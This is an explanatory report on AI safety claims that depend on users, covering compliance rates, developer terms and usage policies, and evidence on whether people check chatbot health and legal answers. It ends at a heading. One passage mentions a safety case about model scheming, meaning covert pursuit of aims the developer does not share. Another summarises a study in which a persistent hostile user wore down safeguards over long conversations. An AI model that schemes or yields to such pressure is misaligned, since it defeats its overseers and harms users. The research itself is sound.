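# AI safety claims that depend on how users behave

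## What is a safety claim that depends on the user?

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a product's risk of harm is acceptably low. AI developers make such claims in launch posts, sales material and system cards, which are documents that describe a model, its tests and its limits. Often the claim holds only if users act in certain ways. A chatbot may be safe enough for medical questions if the user checks the answer. An AI agent that edits a company's files may be safe enough if someone reads each permission prompt (the agent's request for approval before it acts) and refuses the bad ones. A user condition is anything users must do, or avoid doing, for a safety claim to hold. The compliance rate is the share of relevant occasions on which users meet that condition.

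Engineers routinely attach conditions to safety claims. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, limits the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". In AI, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that safety cases mostly consist of conditional claims based on test results. Some of those conditions concern things other than users, such as the type of data the system handles. At most a tenth of the studies tied the claims to monitoring after release, so a condition can easily remain an assumption that nobody checks after release.

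### Open and hidden conditions

Developers state some conditions openly, such as the instruction under the chat box to verify the answer. Their usage policies, which list forbidden or restricted uses, contain many more.

Other user conditions come from the design of a test. A published result holds for people who use the product the way the developer tested it. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. If the tests behind a safety claim use single questions, the claim depends on users keeping their conversations short, although nobody has asked them to.

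How much a conversation's length affects safety depends on the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one language model play a persistent hostile user against three models whose weights anyone can download. The share of safe responses fell from 85–100% on the first turn to 38–61% by the eleventh and 15–44% by turn 101. The experiment used only two harmful prompts and a user trying to get around the safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary long chats. The effect was milder in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark that scored models on both isolated requests and continuing conversations. The two rankings broadly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.73), but a single-request score can mislead in either direction, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third place to eighth in continuing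 conversations and GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first.

The tester's skill can also be a hidden condition of a safety claim. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, summarise a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Tested alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Lay people using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual resources. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, but the gap arose largely from the interaction between person and model, so a test of the model alone cannot detect it. The score from such a test applies to users who give the model the right facts and interpret its reply correctly.

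A safety claim can also depend on a condition that is obvious to its first audience but not to later users. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share, could not cause severe harm in any deployment inside Google. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse the safety case for a fictional robot maker that wanted a coding agent. It did not transfer well, partly because Google DeepMind could take the existence and quality of its own oversight for granted. A customer who relies on the same conclusion has to supply equivalent oversight, and may not realise it.

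### Why developers set conditions at all

No general-purpose tool is safe in every use. A model that can write a firm letter to a tenant can also write a threatening one, and a dose that suits an adult may poison a child. A developer couldn't credibly promise safety without conditions unless it blocked a lot of useful work.

Users also know things the developer cannot see, such as whether a piece of code will run on a test machine or in a hospital, or whether the person asking about an overdose is a nurse. OpenAI has said that in its own product, warning signs in a conversation may appear benign without context from earlier ones. It responded by having a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. A developer can therefore sometimes get the missing facts itself, but in this case that means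 keeping notes on people in distress. A safety claim that depends on the user instead relies on the user, who already knows these facts, to act on them.

This is a good argument for conditions that depend on facts the user knows and can act on. It is a weaker argument for "verify the answer", because people often ask a chatbot questions they don't know the answer to. Even a reasonable condition doesn't justify the developer quoting the harm rate as if every user met it.

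### Four reasons for failure

Users fail to meet a condition because they don't know about it, are unable to meet it, find that it takes too much effort, or intend something else. A compliance rate alone does not distinguish these reasons. If 40% of users fail to check an answer, they may all be unaware that they need to, or all be too busy, and the developer should respond differently in each case.

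When the problem is ignorance, users need information they don't already have. Most have presumably heard that chatbots make mistakes. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, the generic warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, since they give users some idea of which answers to doubt. When the condition is hidden, users don't get even the generic warning.

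Telling users about a condition does not help those who already know of it but cannot meet it. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify a solution to a simple problem, and 59.1% felt able to do so for a complex one. These are participants' own estimates and may well be too high. The remedy is to give the check to a person or tool that can perform it, or to stop offering the product for that use. Age limits raise the same problem, because a child who is too young cannot comply by trying harder.

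A user who is able to comply may still reasonably decide that it takes too much effort. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people ignore computer security advice on passwords and warnings because following all of it would burden them more than the attacks it prevents. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If one answer in fifty is wrong and a check takes three minutes, a user spends two and a half hours for each error found, even if the checks never miss. Lecturing this user is pointless, but making checks easier or asking for fewer of them helps. Blanchard and colleagues report that source citations, which make checking easier, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

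Other users want something the developer has ruled out. Some are malicious, but this group also includes a teenager who enters a false birth date and a lonely person who treats a homework helper as a companion. Warnings and easier checks don't help, because these users aren't trying to comply. The developer has to make the use harder by building refusals into the model, checking ages, or watching for abuse and closing accounts. Much of this behavior is foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the maker's instructions that the maker could reasonably expect, and foreseeability matters a good deal in court.

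Health researchers have a more general version of this scheme, called the COM-B model. As *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* describes it, a behaviour happens only when a person has the capability, the opportunity and enough motivation. Knowledge is part of capability in this model, so the categories don't exactly match the four reasons above. *Identifying barriers to the educational role of midwives in Cyprus* lists nine associated remedies, ranging from education and training to coercion and restriction, and warning labels cover a small part of that range.

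### What failure does to the harm rate

Let *c* be the compliance rate. Then:

overall harm rate = *c* × (harm rate when the condition is met) + (1 − *c*) × (harm rate when it is not)

In an invented example, 0.1% of a product's uses end in harm when users check its output, and 2% do when they don't. The developer advertises the 0.1% figure. If users check 60% of the time, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, more than eight times the advertised rate.

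Nearly all of the harm comes from the second term, the occasions when users don't check. If the developer halves the harm rate for users who check, to 0.05%, the headline figure is twice as good, but the overall rate falls only from 0.86% to 0.83%. Raising compliance can lower the overall rate far more, but users would have to check on about 95% of occasions to bring it down to 0.2%, which is still double the original headline. When the two harm rates are this far apart, a safety claim depends mostly on how often users comply, regardless of what the developer tested.

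### Average compliance can mislead

The example so far treats all occasions alike. In reality most answers are fine, and checking them makes no difference. Safety depends on how often users check the dangerous ones.

In the example, 2,000 out of 100,000 occasions are dangerous, meaning that the output is wrong and will cause harm unless someone catches the error. A check catches 95% of these errors. As before, 2% of occasions end in harm with no checking, and 0.1% do with universal checking. The cases below keep average compliance at 60% and vary only where the checking happens.

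| Compliance on dangerous occasions | Compliance on all occasions | Harms per 100,000 occasions | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 290 | 0.29% |
| 60% | 60% | 860 | 0.86% |
| 20% | 60% | 1,620 | 1.62% |
| 0% | 98% | 2,000 | 2.00% |

The same 60% average can go with a harm rate of 0.29% or 1.62%. The last row is the extreme case, in which users check every harmless answer and none of the harmful ones. Compliance is 98%, but the product is as dangerous as if nobody checked anything. Putting 98% into the formula with the original two harm rates would have predicted about 0.14%. The formula is still correct, but it requires the harm rates for the occasions that users actually check and actually skip, and a test that has people check everything cannot measure those rates.

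There is some evidence that users can't sense when a chatbot is wrong. If they could, they would be near the top of the table. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people were given six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The researchers logged which websites people opened, and found that 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were not predictably more likely to check when its answer was wrong. That puts them in the second row, where the average is a fair guide. Things would be worse for a product whose errors cluster in complex problems, which people feel least able to verify.

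The chatbot in that experiment was wrong half the time, but dangerous occasions are usually much rarer, and even people who are looking for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. The average effect is probably somewhat inflated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and because instant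 feedback, which real jobs seldom provide, strengthens it. The studies also tested image searches, and reading a chatbot's answer or a permission prompt may work differently.

If something similar does hold for AI output, the compliance rate will not reveal it. Suppose that in the invented example, compliance is 60% on every kind of occasion and rarity raises the share of errors that a check misses from 5% to 30%. Harms rise from 860 to 1,160 per 100,000, even though users check just as often. A developer who tests reviewers on a set where half the items are bad would also tend to measure better checking than the product will get in use, so catch rates for permission prompts could be too high if they come from such tests.

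## What do AI developers require of users, and where do they say so?

Anyone measuring how often users comply with a condition first needs to know what the condition is, and developers spread their conditions over several documents. Some are in system cards or model cards, and others are in usage policies. Companies use their terms of use to set age limits, tell users to check output and cap their own liability if something goes wrong. Help pages explain some of these rules in plainer language. People who open an account accept the terms and, through them, the usage policy, but they can do so without ever seeing a system card or a help page.

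### Model cards and what they leave out

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template has an "intended use" section for the primary intended uses, the primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. In a worked example for a model that detects smiles in photographs, they suggest uses such as finding the smiling pictures in a collection. They rule out detecting emotion because the people who labeled the images went by how faces looked, which may not match how anyone felt. This exclusion is about as good as a user condition can be, because it names the wrong use and gives a reason to avoid it.

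A model card isn't a contract. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers' licenses and terms of service generally don't refer to the card, so a use the card lists as out of scope doesn't breach them. A developer that wants to close an account over such a use must also ban it in the usage policy.

System cards from the largest developers now mostly report test results, and how much a reader can learn from such documents varies a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 items. Twelve published tests of what their model could do. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and three showed how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM gave outsiders enough information to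 repeat its risk tests. A reader who can't see the test prompts may have no way to tell which users a result applies to, so unstated conditions are hard to find.

Cards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are often thinner. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Nearly all (99.6%) had a card and 75.2% had something specific on safety, but only 21.2% came with a usage policy. The safety figure is probably too high, because it came from a keyword search and one vague warning could contain several keywords. The researchers complain that safety sections often give only disclaimers like "may generate harmful content" and describe no observed failures. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its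 Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the cards and licenses don't mention it, so someone who reads everything that comes with a Qwen download still won't know the policy exists.

Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the depth of safety documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the top tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular ones had longer model cards. These results can both be true, since a long card may be mostly installation instructions and code examples. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) drew up a list of documentation items from 240 widely used projects and describes performance as over-reported and risk and accountability as under-reported. One person did all the coding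 for that study, so it is supporting evidence at most.

### The conditions users agree to

AI developers set binding conditions for users in their terms of use and usage policies. The table lists the main ones for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's conditions come from its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026. Anthropic's come from its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, and its *Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current version of that policy to November 12, 2026.

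| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Age and parental consent | Terms: "at least 13 years old"; anyone under 18 needs a parent's or guardian's permission | Terms: "at least 18 years old", or older where local law requires |
| Checking output | Terms: users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it | Terms: no reliance on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy" |
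| No sole reliance | Terms: output is not "a sole source of truth" or "a substitute for professional advice" | Terms: covered by the duty to confirm, plus a ban on relying on Claude to trade securities |
| Review in high-stakes uses | Usage policies: no "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Usage Policy: "A qualified person must meaningfully review" the advice or decision first |
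| Banned purposes (examples) | Usage policies: weapons, promoting self-harm, "real money gambling", "academic dishonesty" | Usage Policy: weapons, promoting self-harm, disinformation, all sexually explicit content |
| Supervising agents | No separate rule in these two documents; the rule on automating high-stakes actions applies | Usage Policy: users must ensure that their agents comply; Terms: users are responsible for "all Actions" |

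The duty to check, as written, is hard to measure. OpenAI tells users to evaluate output, with human review "as appropriate", but doesn't define what counts, so either a quick skim or hours of research might satisfy it. Anthropic is more definite, since independent confirmation presumably means using a source other than Claude, but its rule covers every output and every action. Hardly anyone can follow that literally. A person who asks for a synonym won't confirm it elsewhere, and probably shouldn't bother. An auditor who wants a compliance rate has to decide when checking matters and what counts as a check, because the developers have done neither.

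OpenAI and Anthropic are both stricter in their consumer terms than in their usage policies, which also cover business customers. OpenAI's terms forbid using output about someone in ways that could affect them legally or materially, which rules out credit, job, housing and medical decisions. Its usage policies allow automated decisions in the same areas if a human reviews them. A landlord who uses the consumer version of ChatGPT to help choose between tenants, and reviews the result, complies with the usage policies on this point but breaches the terms. Anthropic's terms forbid consumers to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities or to get advice about them. Its usage policy allows personalized investment recommendations once a qualified person has reviewed them. The companies may well intend these differences, but a user who reads only one of the documents can come away with the wrong rule.

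Each company's age limits apply to its own service. A 16-year-old can't open a Claude account, but Anthropic lets other organizations offer minors products built on Claude if they follow extra guidelines. A minor can therefore use Claude without breaking Anthropic's age limit for accounts.

Developers also change who has to comply. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited the company's high-risk requirements to cases where consumers see the model's output, and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such exemption and applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, including ranking job applicants and setting insurance prices. It also defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate output in the relevant field, plus a license where the law requires one. OpenAI asks only for "human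 review" of high-stakes actions, so a reviewer who couldn't recognize a bad medical decision would seem to meet that requirement.

### Bans, and how little developers disclose about enforcing them

Usage policies consist mostly of bans. In April 2024 Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. For each developer he looked first in the terms of service, then in the license of its main model, then in any other document that either of these made binding. He read each policy line by line and grouped restrictions together only if their wording nearly matched. Anthropic had 69 restrictions, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the business-software company Writer 14. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, but medical advice appeared in only eight, weapons in seven and plagiarism in four.

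These counts overstate how much developers disagree. A policy that bans all illegal activity already covers many uses of weapons, but Klyman's method didn't count that coverage. Some differences are real, however, and have lasted. OpenAI currently bans real-money gambling, which Anthropic doesn't list. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI's narrower list names sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual material involving minors. People who switch between chatbots can't assume the rules they know still apply.

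Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The 2025 Transparency Index, which he co-wrote, has five items on usage policies. All 13 companies earned both points for stating who may use their model and for what purposes. The other three items cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. Based on the percentages that Wan and colleagues report, the companies together earned 19 of the 39 points available for these three items.

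Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points. Google missed one, OpenAI and xAI missed two each, and Meta missed three, getting no credit for explaining how or how often it enforces its rules. The scores measure disclosure, so a company could earn full marks and still enforce badly. They date from 2025, and companies may have published more since.

Even good enforcement statistics wouldn't give a compliance rate. A count of closed accounts covers only the violations a developer caught, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many it missed and how much people used the product. Usage is among the subjects developers disclose least about. Companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data, and Wan and colleagues found none that published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most consumer-facing companies,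 partly because it released findings from a million consumer conversations.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to write these documents anyway, and the most practical is enforcement. Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn people, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. Taking these steps against a paying customer without a published rule would look arbitrary, and the customer would have little to argue against on appeal. OpenAI also uses its policy to explain exceptions, such as national security work, which requires its approval.

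A written policy can also shape how the model is trained. Klyman cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, in which the company described removing some erotic content that violated its policies from the training data and training the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. The harms Meta listed for Llama 2's safety training correspond to the bans in the model's license. To the extent that this training works, safety no longer depends on users obeying the policy.

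For business customers, the documents work more like a specification. A bank has lawyers who read contracts, and it takes on some of the risk when it builds on someone else's model. Wan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why, in their scoring, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high overall as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers can then pass conditions on to their own users. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* require a school to tell its users not to rely on factual output without checking it, so whether a teacher hears this depends on the school.

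The argument that developers can enforce their terms is much stronger for bans than for a duty to check output. Someone who asks a chatbot to write malware leaves a record that the developer can find. Someone who copies a dose from an answer without looking it up usually leaves no sign, so a developer could hardly enforce a duty to check. A clause requiring checks can still shift responsibility to users. OpenAI tells users that they rely on output at their sole risk, and caps its liability at $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater. Both caps apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has also cited its terms in court. Telling people to check is still sensible, but the clause gives a company no evidence that anyone does.

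Klyman warns that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, so an outsider who tests how ChatGPT responds to realistic misuse could lose the account they need for the work.

### Do people read the terms?

Almost nobody reads terms of service, at least in the settings that researchers have studied. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters chose a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read at a normal speed. The students spent 51 seconds on them on average, and 93% agreed to them. The researchers had added clauses that said users' data would be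 shared with the National Security Agency and employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. They report that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

Real shoppers seem no more careful than students signing up for a fake service in a study. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part.

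Neither study involved chatbots, and people can learn a rule without reading the contract. For example, users who never open the terms still see the reminder under the chat box. They are much less likely to know about Anthropic's rule on securities, and a 15-year-old using ChatGPT is much less likely to know that they need a parent's permission. If a developer states a condition only in its terms, an auditor should treat it as hidden from most consumers, even though they have all agreed to it.

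### Where the rules and the product pull apart

OpenAI has had the most trouble with medical and legal advice. In October 2025 it barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, as quoted in the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Viral posts called this a new ban. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that company executives replied that the model's behavior had not changed, and that journalists who tested ChatGPT found it still drafted legal documents. OpenAI's August 2025 launch post for GPT-5 had called the model the company's best yet for health questions, but added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. A person who described their symptoms and asked what to take was therefore using ChatGPT for something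 OpenAI promoted, but could easily have thought the policy forbade it.

The November 2026 version removes much of the confusion. OpenAI now applies the rule to people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so it no longer clearly covers someone asking about their own health. Readers of the company's help page might miss this change, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" and doesn't list the narrower advice rule separately. Consumers are still supposed to avoid treating ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. That is easiest for people who have a doctor to call, and some people presumably ask ChatGPT because they don't have one.

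Anthropic similarly doesn't make clear whether a qualified person must review Claude's answers to people who ask about their own symptoms. It counts interpreting a person's symptoms to provide a diagnosis as high-risk, and it requires a qualified person to review such advice before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. It exempts general information and help with understanding a diagnosis that a professional has already given. Neither exemption clearly covers someone who asks Claude about their own rash. Anthropic probably doesn't mean to forbid that, but if the requirement does apply, the user gets Claude's answer before anyone qualified has seen it.

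Under Anthropic's consumer terms, individual subscribers who use Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, are responsible for everything the agent does and shouldn't rely on any of its actions without independent confirmation. But people use agents largely to avoid doing every step themselves, and a user who confirms each step loses much of the time saved. Some actions, such as sending an email, are also hard to undo by the time anyone can check them.

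Anthropic requires more when Claude controls dangerous machinery without a person approving each command. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it whenever necessary, and the machine must switch off or otherwise remain safe if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must also enforce limits on things like speed, force and temperature. These limits still work if the person watching looks away. Anthropic's consumer terms contain no similar safeguard for an agent that edits files or sends messages, and they leave the checking to the user.

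## Do people check what a chatbot tells them?

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants checked a great deal and others never did. They knew they were in a study and had only six questions, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave in everyday work. Developers are in the best position to find out how much people check at work, and Anthropic has published some data.

### Checks inside the chat

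*The AI Fluency Index*, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January. Anthropic lists 24 behaviors that it considers signs of safe and effective use, 11 of which are visible in a chat, including checking facts and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. A screener removed greetings, test messages and small talk. Claude Sonnet 4 then labeled each of the 11 behaviors as present or absent in each remaining conversation, so checking one fact counts the same as checking twenty.

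Users checked facts in about 9% of conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16%. When Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question its reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). But they were about 15 points more likely to clarify their goal or specify a format, so they weren't less involved overall.

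The 9% figure counts only checks that Anthropic can see in the chat, and its denominator includes many conversations with nothing that needs checking, so it isn't a compliance rate. People tend to check a finished program outside the chat, by running it. They might also show a document to a colleague or compare an answer with what they already know. Some of the fall with artifacts could therefore be a change in where people check. Anthropic acknowledges most of these problems and adds that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

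### Checks outside the chat: the case of health

Surveys can cover checks that a developer can't see, although they depend on people's memory and honesty. The best figures are about health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a March poll by an American health policy organization, found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. KFF's May poll (2026) found that 29% did so at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

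About 42% of people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, which cites the March poll. But some questions, such as how long a cold lasts, don't need an appointment, and some of the 42% may have looked at a medical website instead. Some of those who did see a doctor would have gone anyway and never mentioned the chatbot, so their visits didn't check its advice.

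Some users, though, ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor, so they can't count on a doctor to check its answer. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. Pew also found that 15% of Americans use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. If a chatbot wrongly tells one of these people to stay at home, nobody qualified will see the mistake until the person gets worse.

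OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users in their terms not to rely on output alone, but some people who ask about health have no practical alternative. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they didn't have a regular one.

In a KFF poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, but the poll didn't test whether they could. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who did so occasionally or never (51%). Regular users may have learned from practice, or confident people may use chatbots more.

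There is little evidence about what people do with a chatbot's advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that studies of self-diagnosis relied largely on what people intended to do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Such self-reports are better evidence than intentions, but weaker than direct observation of what people do.

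### The Oxford trial

An experiment can at least measure how well people do with a chatbot's help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports the randomized trial whose main result was given earlier. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. The doctors agreed on the right response to each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible answer might name.

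The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults, gave each up to two scenarios, and asked what care they would seek and which conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

Each model did very well when the researchers gave it the full scenario. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

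| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The paper's abstract describes the last row as no better than the control group, but the control group did better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it named one a little under half the time. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to the more important decision of what care to seek. Participants with a chatbot chose correctly in about 43% of cases, similar to the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

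In roughly a quarter of the cases, the difference between the first and second rows, the model never mentioned a relevant condition that it could identify from the full facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got narrow replies.

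The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, but a layperson has no particular reason to think it matters.

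At least another 30 points were lost between the second and third rows, where the model had mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so the participants' own judgment added very little.

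Participants rejected much of what the chatbot told them, so this doesn't look much like automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. But they were not very good at identifying what to reject. This is a problem for any safety claim that relies on users to verify medical answers, because a user can check every answer, as the claim requires, and still miss most of the errors.

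The trial's limits could bias its results in either direction. Participants received £2.25 each to play patients. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in pain. The data date from August to October 2024, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do.

Having a language model play the patient would be a cheaper way to repeat the trial. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and found that the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios than people did. A developer who relied on that simulation would have misjudged both how large the problem was and where it occurred. A better simulator might match people more closely, but somebody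 would have to check it against real people first.

### Newer models, but few human users

Most published tests of newer systems don't include human users, so they can't show whether the gap has closed. They do show that the advice itself can still be poor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. According to *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), the documentation at the time said the service ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's best models or to the service today.

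Stronger models made fewer dangerous errors in a different setting. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave simulated messages to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 5.5% or 6.7% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, depending on the analysis. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how the tester asks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), changing the format raised accuracy on the same scenarios by 2.9 to 17.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.6 models.

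Better models should help with the last stage in the Oxford table, because users would have fewer wrong suggestions to reject. They may also ask better follow-up questions.

### Lawyers, who have a duty to check

The Oxford participants may have failed because they had no medical training and nothing at stake. Lawyers are trained in the law and responsible for what they sign, and judges can fine or suspend them for errors. Checking whether a cited case exists is also easy, because the answer is a clear yes or no. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for looking up citations.

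Lawyers still file briefs that cite invented cases. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

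Most of these cases involve people representing themselves. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the 100 entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because that depends on how much each group files and how often it uses AI.

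Ignorance can't explain all of the lawyers' failures. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up case, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Others seem to have trusted a professional brand. Vaquill quotes an April 2026 appeals court decision about a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The court warned that risks remain even with tools from trusted providers.

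### Why the counts don't give a rate

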